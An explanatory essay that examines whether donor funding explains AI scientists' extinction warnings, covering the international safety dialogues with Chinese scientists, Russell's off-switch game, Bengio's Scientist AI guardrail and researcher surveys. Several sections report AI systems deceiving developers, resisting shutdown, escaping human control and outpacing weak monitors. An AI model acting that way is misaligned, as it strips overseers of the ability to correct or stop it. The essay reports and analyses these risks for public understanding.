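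They recommend much more specific remedies than Yao or Zhang has proposed alone. They ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument that a system will stay within agreed limits, as aviation companies already do. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and governments would be ready to license the most capable systems or halt their development.

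We can't tell which parts Yao or Zhang contributed. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), a press release for the paper, includes comments from eight authors, none based in China.

The acknowledgements also serve as a declaration of interests, but they are nearly useless for tracing safety philanthropy. They list outside posts and companies, such as Jeff Clune's advisory role at Google DeepMind and Dawn Song's presidency of Oasis Labs, and report nothing for Yao or Zhang. They name no charitable donor for anyone, not even Russell, whose centre at Berkeley is a well-known recipient of safety philanthropy, so they can't show that the other authors had no such funding.

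### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao, Zhang, Russell and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio convened the first of these meetings at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. FAR.AI, an American safety research non-profit, organised it in partnership with Russell's centre and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts discussions of public affairs. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI says the purpose was to prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction.

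The Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI. It later became independent, though *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) notes that FAR.AI's chief executive joined its board. Most of its known money comes from the donors the critics complain about. Good Ventures lists two Open Philanthropy grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists two from Jaan Tallinn in 2024, $580,000 for the forum and $500,000 for the dialogues. The Packard Foundation, which has much broader interests, lists another $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026 in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Safety philanthropy supplied 83% of the total of about $2.7 million.

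These grants came too late to have paid for the first meeting, except possibly the Open Philanthropy ones, which are undated on that page. Yao and Zhang are not listed as recipients of any of the grants. Chinese institutions have also contributed. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the fourth dialogue.

At each meeting, participants try to produce a text that people from both sides can sign. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the first one in English and Chinese. In the English version, the signatories believe that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version uses 将 ("will") instead of "may". This still describes only a risk, but it at least shows that Yao and Zhang did not sign a softer statement for readers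 at home than for foreigners. Zhang's own institute at Tsinghua University published the Chinese text.

That text also included calls for compulsory registration of powerful models and for "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. Participants in the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, proposed some of these red lines. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) reports that they included bans on AI that improves or copies itself and on AI that develops weapons of mass destruction. The third dialogue was in Venice later that year.

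The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on loss of control. Writing for a Chinese state-media site, Gu (2025) reports the reasoning behind the dialogue's statement in *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*. It holds that existing systems have already deceived their developers, so systems smarter than people might escape human control, or criminals might exploit them, with catastrophic results. Yao signed the statement in the same month as his Shanghai interview.

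The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, turned mainly to misuse by people. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), warns that groups with few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological attacks may follow. It calls for testing before release, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. It mentions loss of control only among broader future risks. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang both signed. If donors were using these meetings to keep scientists talking about extinction, the London text did little to serve that aim.

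### Could contact explain their views?

| | Andrew Yao | Ya-Qin Zhang | Zeng Yi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known warning of extinction or loss of control before October 2023 | None | Signed the declaration in May | Signed it, wrote an article, briefed the UN |
| Known earlier contact with the safety field | On stage with Russell in June 2023 | The declaration itself | Co-wrote a paper with Cambridge researchers in 2020 |
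| Mechanism in his own words | Models that deceive, with no guarantees | None in these statements | A superintelligence with no reason to protect us |

It is plausible that Russell persuaded Yao to take existential risk seriously, and the public record roughly fits that explanation. We know of no statement by Yao about loss of control or extinction before the first dialogue, and in June 2023 he described a different danger. Four months later, after at least one long public conversation with Russell, he signed a text about existential risk.

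We would also expect to see this if Yao had already been worried in private, or if the technology had changed his mind, as it did Hinton's that spring. Yao signed the statement at Ditchley Park, but he was also one of the four people who called the meeting, which suggests that he already cared about its subject. Russell was on the academic committee of Tsinghua's AI governance institute by May 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023). Synced (2023) lists Hinton, Russell and OpenAI's Sam Altman as speakers at the same Beijing conference as Yao that June, so Yao had several chances to hear the argument before any dialogue took place.

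The dates are clearer for Zhang, who endorsed the concern five months before the first dialogue, so the dialogues can't have been its source. But he endorsed it by signing a sentence written by a safety-funded organisation, so it is unclear where he first encountered the idea. Zeng also made his own arguments before the dialogues, but his contact with the field goes back further. His co-authors in 2020 included researchers at CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded.

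This makes the Chinese signatories much weaker evidence of independent discovery than their distance from California suggests. It doesn't mean that money bought their views. If Russell convinced Yao, he did it by talking to him, and Yao is well equipped to judge an argument about computers. The *Science* paper adds little independent evidence to the first dialogue, because six people signed both and both call for a third of research spending to go to safety.

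### What the Chinese state rewards

Yao and Zhang work at a state university, and officials in Beijing have their own reasons to encourage talk of AI safety. The government has set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, and MIRI lists Yao, Zeng and Xue among the association's leaders. MIRI depends on safety philanthropy and wants an international agreement to stop superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding signs of official Chinese concern about AI safety. Zeng's warnings have appeared in the party's main newspaper, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English. Warning about AI in these terms is unlikely to damage a scientist's career and may well help it.

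There is also a strategic motive, since American companies have the strongest models and a general slowdown would give Chinese companies time to catch up. Zeng told People's Daily that developed countries with advanced technology had a particular duty not to develop superintelligence blindly, and he praised China's own proposals for governing AI. This doesn't make him insincere, but Beijing can easily accept his version of the warning.

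But official support for "AI safety" doesn't imply a belief that AI might kill everyone. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and it covers data leaks and false information as well as runaway machines. Some people close to the policy debate distrust talk of extinction. A commentary from Tsinghua University's centre for international security describes "existential risks" as an American emphasis that draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes its companies essential partners in controlling them. China Daily's Asian edition also published a sceptical column, Edesess (2026), *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'*. Yao could have said nothing about extinction, or dismissed it as an American obsession, without obviously offending anyone in power.

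Limits on dissent in China probably affect the remedies these researchers propose more than how much they fear AI. It would be risky for a Chinese scientist to say that his government's AI programme endangers humanity, and much safer to call for international cooperation. Signing a joint text gives him some protection. The *Science* paper lists China with the United States, the European Union and Britain among the governments that have taken first steps, then says that their plans "fall critically short". Yao and Zhang put their names to that criticism, which is about as close as either has come in these texts to criticising Beijing.

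Other Chinese experts have since spoken abroad about extinction. In 2026 Zeng and Xue joined an event on the existential risks of AI, chaired by the American senator Bernie Sanders. According to the transcript at Pekingnology, the experts were asked whether Hinton exaggerates with his estimate of 10–20%, and whether Yao exaggerates when he speaks of existential risks. Zeng sided with the two men and said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Tsinghua University evidently saw no need to hide the discussion, since it published its own account, in which the speakers call loss of control a plausible outcome. But Zeng and Xue might never have appeared if the authorities had disapproved, and other Chinese scientists may be keeping less welcome warnings to themselves.

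## Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the funded peers

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are about as eminent as Hinton, and both received safety-philanthropy money years before he did. Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, founded Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. If grants make scientists fear extinction, these two should have become afraid after receiving the money, and probably sooner than unfunded colleagues.

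### Russell's worry came before his grants

The 1995 first edition of Russell's textbook had a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. In May 2014 he wrote a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, arguing that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. He had no known safety grant at the time, so he belongs in the comparison group as of 2014. He did have an unpaid connection through one of his co-authors, Max Tegmark, who had just helped found the Future of Life Institute.

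By August 2016 Russell had about $340,000 from that institute, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. He also had $280,000 from the American military's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Open Philanthropy then recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch a research centre under him, an award the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) dates to 29 August. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists another grant of $200,000 in November 2019, and its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists one of $11,955,246 in January 2021. The three grants total $17.7 million.

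Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly for his views. Its staff wrote in 2016 that he seemed more focused on reducing these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of. Two days after the award, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) said he had become an increasingly strong advocate of AI safety "in recent years". The centre did depend on the grant, since Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce one without substantial new money.

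Russell's description of the danger barely changed. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* quotes him as saying that he wrote his 2019 book *Human Compatible* to show how superintelligence could be "the last event in human history", and what people can do to avoid that. He had used nearly the same words in 2014. His position on policy changed later. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and that October he helped convene the first of the dialogues with Chinese scientists. He did both within a year of ChatGPT's release and more than two years after his last big grant.

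### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines with the wrong purpose. Like Hinton, Russell expects such a machine to resist being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He has also proposed a way to build a machine that wouldn't resist.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch. It can announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is good for the human, but it isn't certain whether this plan is.

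Suppose a good plan is worth +10 to her and a bad one −10, and the robot thinks the plan is 60% likely to be good. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and she judges correctly, she allows a good plan and stops a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore expects a better result if it leaves the switch alone, even if nobody has ordered it to obey.

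The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot grows more confident, and it can vanish if the human makes mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is 100% confident gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision, and it loses whenever the human makes what looks to it like a mistake. An ordinary machine with a fixed objective is in this position because it treats the objective as certain. If its makers specified the objective wrongly, the machine will be just as certain, and it will treat the human's attempt to stop it as an error to work around.

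When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot should defer as long as the human is less likely than the robot to misjudge the plan. If *p* is the robot's confidence and *e* is the human's error rate, waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e* and acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10, so waiting is better whenever *e* is less than 1 − *p*.

That is sensible but not very reassuring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Hinton thinks we will all be in roughly the toddler's position. If he is right, a robot built as Russell recommends could stop deferring to us. This would do no harm if the robot had correctly learnt what people want, but it would be a disaster if it had become confident of something false.

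Making the robot permanently unsure wouldn't solve the problem, because it would keep stopping to ask. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that such a robot would be too inefficient to be useful. The game also assumes that the robot starts out trying to benefit the human, but nobody knows how to give a large neural network that aim reliably.

The paper appeared in November 2016, three months after the centre's launch, but Open Philanthropy's page about the launch lists the same line of research, including objectives with partly undefined terms, such as "health", and machines that infer people's values. So Russell brought the programme to Open Philanthropy. He may not have had it before the Future of Life Institute funded him, though his 2014 warning came before that funding.

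### Bengio had the money for years before he was alarmed

Bengio's dates run as follows:

- 2014: A person who spoke to Bengio at a conference finds him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue", according to a comment in *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a forum thread about the 2017 award.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy recommends $2.4 million over four years for safety research at Mila, of which $1.6 million is for Bengio and his co-investigators. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) gives the date as July, while Good Ventures' page for the same grant gives May.
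- 2019: He reads Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication and recommends it publicly.
- March 2023: He signs the letter calling for a pause.
- May 2023: He publishes two essays on how people could lose control of AI.
- June 2025: He launches LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, with about $30 million, much of it from safety donors.

Bengio's view had evidently shifted by 2017. The forum commenters, who supported the cause and were pleased to have won over a famous researcher, credit a Future of Life Institute conference earlier that year and David Krueger, a graduate student who ran safety meetups at Mila. Open Philanthropy's staff found "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on AI safety and theirs. That is hard to reconcile with his August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, in which he says he had thought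 human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that existential concerns would matter only in a distant future. He probably agreed with the funder that the research was worth doing but saw no urgency.

Even Russell's book didn't change that. Bengio followed the argument intellectually, but kept feeling good about his work while "somehow looking the other way". In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, he says he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, which is consistent with the August essay only if he was interested without being worried.

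When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He had spent over two years on a method for giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, which he regarded as the main thing they lacked. Then GPT-4 showed clear progress at it, apparently through more computing power and better training rather than any new principle. If his own method might close the rest of the gap, human-level AI could be close. He changed his estimate of when it would arrive to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

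He also had a grandson, then 20 months old. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from April 2025, Bengio says he had known the safety arguments from books and conversations but did not take them seriously until he thought about whether his children and grandchild would have a life in 10 or 20 years. The August essay suggests why this took so long. He thinks researchers find it painful to believe that their life's work may be destructive, so they find reasons not to. If he is right, scientists have a motive for complacency unrelated to donors or AI companies' salaries.

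### How things could go wrong, according to Bengio

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, one of the essays of May 2023, Bengio lays out his case almost as a proof:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because its copies could pool their experience and read far more than anyone can.
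3. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals.
4. So someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals of its own, including subgoals it has set itself.
5. Unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity, such a system could do catastrophic harm, perhaps endangering the species.

The conclusion is only that this could happen. Bengio considers the objection that future engineers may learn to align such systems well enough. He replies that they haven't yet and that a large difference in power would amplify a slight misalignment. He gives the example of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus to kill much of humanity. Hinton used a very similar example in 2026. The second step is also Hinton's argument, and in August 2023 Bengio credited it to a talk Hinton had given at Cambridge that May. Bengio added that speech carries about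 39 bits a second.

Bengio gives more weight than Hinton to people who would create a rogue AI on purpose. He argues that once a recipe for one is widely available, one genocidal person with the right skills is enough to create it. He also worries about people who keep perfect control of their AI. In the April 2025 talk, he said that a couple of countries and a few companies might use a safe superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Solving Russell's problem would not prevent that, and might make it easier.

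### Scientist AI

Bengio told the same audience that an AI needs both the capability and the intention to cause a disaster deliberately. He doubts that anyone will stop capabilities from growing, so he wants to remove the intention. He proposes building "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. He first published the idea on 7 May 2023, in *AI Scientists*, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops it into a research plan.

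The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, each with a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to the likelier ones. For a question about harm, the calculation is

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

added up over all the theories.

Suppose two theories remain consistent with the data. One has a 95% probability and implies that a proposed action is harmless, while the other has a 5% probability and implies a 40% chance of disaster. The average risk is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. If people set the limit at one in 1,000, a Scientist AI would block the action. A system that had settled on the likelier theory would report no danger, and Bengio fears that ordinary training produces such systems. He wants to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks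 the actions less trustworthy agents propose before they take them. He also wants to use it for scientific research and for designing safer successors.

A good guardrail must not lie, so Bengio also wants to change what the system learns from. Companies now train models first to imitate what people write and then to please them. Bengio compares the result to an actor and would rather train a psychologist. If a job applicant says "I agree with you", a model trained to imitate learns to say such things. Bengio's system would record only that the applicant said it, then look for the most likely explanation, which may be that the applicant wants the job.

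Predictions can also be a way of acting on the world, since a forecast may change an election. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence.

*Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists* groups the idea with older proposals for "tool" and "oracle" AI, which safety researchers had debated for years. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that if somebody asks how to cure cancer, the answer may be a list of steps that includes building an agent. It also doubts that a system can seek out information well without some agency. The first objection is less damaging to the guardrail, which only has to estimate how likely a plan is to cause harm, but the second applies to both uses. A guardrail that learns passively may understand the world less well than the agents it is meant to check, and Bengio himself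 says that capable agents will eventually overrun weak monitors.

Bengio's and Russell's schemes both rely on making machines less certain. Russell's robot is unsure what people want but still aims to provide it, while Bengio's machine is unsure how the world works and has no goal. Bengio's essay of 7 May recommends Russell's *Human Compatible* and summarises its solution. Some of his framing therefore came from a colleague whose centre received money from safety donors, though Russell was making the basic argument before that funding.

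### Did the grant produce the alarm?

If the 2017 grant had made Bengio afraid, the likeliest time for him to say so was between 2017 and 2021, while the money was arriving. Open Philanthropy's staff planned to talk to him after six months and every year after that, and to decide in 2020 whether to renew. He had every reason to sound worried before that decision. Instead he raised the alarm about six years after the award and two years after the grant was due to end. (Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $2 million for safety research at Mila. Its page for that grant has no date, so the money may have come before or after he spoke out.)

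The same award included $800,000 for his McGill University colleagues Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup. Neither became a leading public voice on extinction, and Pineau went on to run AI research at Meta. Bengio had also taken larger sums from industry. In 2016 Google gave him and seven others $3.37 million. He told VentureBeat, in *Google forms Montreal AI research group*, that this was more than they had received from any private company before. Until 2023, his opinions seem to have suited Google better than his safety funders.

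Exposure to new AI systems explains the timing much better than Bengio's grant does, since Hinton changed his mind at about the same time with no known grant for his own work. Hinton did so in early 2023 after seeing what Google's PaLM could do, and Bengio did so that winter and spring because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both had known the arguments for years but had thought there was plenty of time.

A critic could reply that the grant influenced Bengio slowly. Open Philanthropy's staff hoped that he would join the AI safety community and that his students would talk to Open Philanthropy's advisers and other grantees, though it did not ask him for public warnings. After six years of such contact, he might still not have been worried but have known the argument well enough for a surprising chatbot to convince him. His own account is consistent with this. In the August 2023 essay, he thanks Krueger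 and says that after signing the letter he read more about AI safety, a literature that donors had done a lot to finance.

If the grant had prepared Bengio in this way, we would expect funded scientists to react to the new systems sooner than unfunded ones. Bengio went public more than a month before Hinton, but Hinton was still working for Google and says he kept quiet because of it. John Hopfield, who has no known safety grant, signed the same letter as Bengio. Three people are too few to rule out that funding led scientists to react some months sooner. But Hinton came to the same fear without a grant, so it is unlikely that the grant was necessary.

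Slow influence more plausibly explains Bengio's vocabulary. By May 2023 he was writing about instrumental goals, misalignment and "wireheading" (a system seizing control of its own reward signal), all terms from the safety literature. Hinton, who had read less of that literature, used everyday examples such as babies and spoons.

### Why they offer technical remedies

Bengio and Russell each have a design for a safer machine, while Hinton only hopes that somebody will build one that cares about us. A critic might attribute this difference to funding. Safety donors pay for research, so they favour people who think research can help, and the head of a funded laboratory can hardly announce that the problem has no solution. Open Philanthropy's 2017 terms also gave it some influence over the research. Bengio could pursue whatever safety projects he liked, but if he spent half or more of the money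 on directions the funder found unpromising, it would probably not renew his funding.

This explanation is partial at best, because Russell had his research programme before Open Philanthropy paid for it, and Bengio published the outline of Scientist AI two years before he launched LawZero. Scientist AI also grew out of his existing work on training neural networks to approximate probabilities, which he would presumably have done even without a safety grant. Open Philanthropy's advisers had reservations about parts of Bengio's 2017 plan, but it gave him the full amount he said he could use.

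Their stage of career may matter more than their donors. Bengio and Russell run laboratories full of students, and laboratory heads propose work for their students. Hinton was giving up technical work when he left Google. Separating the two explanations would require an active laboratory head with no safety funding or a retired scientist with a lot of it, and none of these three men fits either description.

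Neither Bengio nor Russell relies on engineering alone. Bengio wrote in his first essay on Scientist AI that it would leave the political problem unsolved, because nothing in the design stops somebody else from building a dangerous agent. He suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless their makers could prove them safe. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), he says that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong is unacceptable to him. The title is much more optimistic than anything he wrote in 2023. Having a laboratory devoted to a solution may be part of the reason, though Hinton has also become a little less scared without one.

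LawZero's funding now extends beyond safety philanthropy. At its launch, LawZero (2025) named the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as donors. The last of these manages funds for other donors, so its contribution may have come from someone else. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put the total at $30 million, and The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* noted that many of the backers belong to the effective altruism movement. In August 2025, a grant from the Gates Foundation, better known for global health, helped bring the total to over US$35 million, according to LawZero's announcement.

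In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, about six times the total it had reported raising by August 2025. The two governments have their own aims, and the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions LawZero as a possible partner in an alliance meant to reduce the two countries' dependence on foreign technology.

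In 2025 LawZero said it had chosen to be a non-profit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". Its current home page, where it thanks its government partners, mentions only market pressures. The edit may be innocent, but LawZero's funders have also changed, and the new ones are governments.

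## How common the concern is among researchers without such funding

A few famous cases can't show how many AI researchers share the concern, because anyone who looks for worried scientists will find some. Surveys are better suited to that. No large survey of AI researchers is known to have asked who funded their work, so none allows a direct comparison between those with and without safety grants. But most people in the field work on ordinary problems for universities and companies and have never had a safety grant, so they will make up most of the respondents to a field-wide survey unless the funded minority responds at a much higher rate.

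### The 5% answer

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a small project that studies the future of AI. They published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues and offered them $50 each to answer. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate they put at 15%.

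Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second covered only cases where people's inability to control AI was the cause. The third was the same as the first but covered only the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% to the first and third versions and 10% to the second. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

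The 10% is odd because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the people who got the second one are unlikely to have been more pessimistic to begin with. Naming a scenario probably makes it easier to imagine, and if a few words can double the median, the difference between 5% and 10% isn't very meaningful.

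The word "disempowerment" is also a problem, because someone who expects machines to take over but leave people alive could give a high probability. AI Impacts concedes in its methods *FAQ* that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability.

AI Impacts has closer ties to the safety donors than a university survey team normally would. Open Philanthropy has given it grants, and some of its 2022 survey invitations carried MIRI's name. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. A critic would reply that easy funding from like-minded donors is exactly the problem. AI Impacts' stronger answer is that it spent about $100,000 paying respondents so that people with no interest in the subject would take part, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted a biased sample.

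The dates are more awkward for the critics. AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 and 738 in 2022, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives a median of 5% in both years for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. It was still 5% in 2023. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety grew greatly over those years, yet the typical researcher's answer did not move. Then again, it didn't move after ChatGPT either, which came out between the last two surveys. People like round numbers, and a median may be too blunt to register a change in a minority. (A different team got 2% on a similar question, so 5% is not a constant of nature.)

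AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 follow-up survey and sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This survey also came well before the AI agents of 2026.

### Did worried people answer more often?

With 85% of the invited researchers missing, the result could reflect who bothered to reply. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who gave the 2026 Hinton Lecture, put numbers on this in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Suppose that 40% of respondents give extinction at least a 10% chance, and that such people are three times as likely to answer as everyone else. If *s* is the share among respondents and *r* is how many times likelier they are to answer, the share among all researchers is

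*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 18%

which Christiano rounds to 20%. To get an overall response rate of 15%, about 33% of the worried and 11% of the unworried would have to reply. That is a big gap for an invitation that described the subject only as the future of AI progress. And 18% of 20,000 is still 3,600 people, almost certainly more than safety donors were paying in 2023.

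AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs. Nearly everyone with a safety grant for their own work should be in that group. Even if everyone in the group had such a grant and gave the highest answers in the survey, the median without them would be roughly the 45th percentile of the original answers, which AI Impacts reports was also 5%. Funded respondents therefore can't explain the median, though this calculation doesn't account for people who never replied.

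Among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median estimate was again 5%. Donors don't pay people to work on a question they have hardly considered, so these answers are very good evidence that a researcher can assign a real probability to extinction without being paid to. But they are poor evidence that many researchers share Hinton's alarm, because a number made up on the spot is little sign of fear.

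The 5% figure may not reflect what respondents believe. AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues showed people examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. AI Impacts knows of only one such result, and points out that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a per cent would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. That argument seems right for the people who said 20%, but less obviously right for those who said 5% because it sounded small.

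Critics have also objected to the choice of whom to invite. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complains that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation and suspects that junior people, who get less email, are more likely to respond. The choice of sample can affect the results more than any grant. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to nearly the same question, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are not a representative sample.

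### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London appears to have found the opposite. In June and July 2024 it invited 99,516 authors of AI papers, chosen at random from a large online archive, and offered them no payment. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited.

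The main question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. Only 3.4%, about 126 people, named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Several others cover closely related fears:

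| Category | Share of answers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI taking over |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | High-stakes decisions by AI that may not share our interests |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI approaching before we are ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency as AI becomes more capable |

Together these come to at most 12%, and less if some answers fell into more than one category. That total would make fear of powerful AI the most common concern, unless malicious use and misuse were also merged, which would come to about 20%. Most researchers named other concerns, however the answers are grouped.

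This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and considers a flood of fake news certain can sensibly name fake news as the main worry, so all 4,260 people could have believed in a 5% risk of extinction and still have produced the same list. The question about probability counts everyone who won't rule extinction out, including those who worry more about something else. The question about worries shows that Hinton and Bengio are unusual in putting extinction first, as are most of the scientists who signed declarations about it.

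Other answers are consistent with this. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents thought AI's overall benefits outweighed its risks, 33% thought they were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone could hardly be in the 54%, though someone who put the chance at 5% might be.

The British government's research funder, UK Research and Innovation, paid for this survey, according to the first report on the results, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The funder has no obvious stake in whether people fear extinction. The team did have a view, though. O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to a focus on "long-term, speculative risks", and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers her title's question with "Our survey suggests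 not". Both teams chose a kind of question that tends to give the answer they found interesting, but nobody has shown that either did so dishonestly.

O'Donovan and colleagues recorded whether respondents worked in universities, companies or the public sector, but safety grants go to all three, so this doesn't show who received them. Comparing respondents by their beliefs about artificial general intelligence was more useful. Half thought it inevitable, and 5% of those named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. This is consistent with Hinton and Bengio, who became alarmed only when they decided that such machines were close.

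### Familiarity and fear

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their objections to safety arguments and their knowledge of basic safety ideas. The experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. Some 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the principle behind Hinton's argument about control. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

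People who worry about AI like this finding because it suggests that sceptics haven't read the arguments. But worried people also have more reason to read them. Donors paid for much of this literature, so a critic could take the same correlation as a sign that donors spread the fear by funding books and courses. Testing these explanations would require giving the arguments to randomly chosen researchers and seeing who changes their mind. The survey of 111 people shows only that many experts accept or reject a conclusion without knowing the standard argument for it.

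### Evidence from 2026

The newer evidence is more alarming but less directly about extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered over several rounds and could revise their views after seeing the group's. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A bad hurricane can cause losses that large, and a million deaths is about one in 8,000 people worldwide, so an expert could accept these estimates and still consider extinction absurd.

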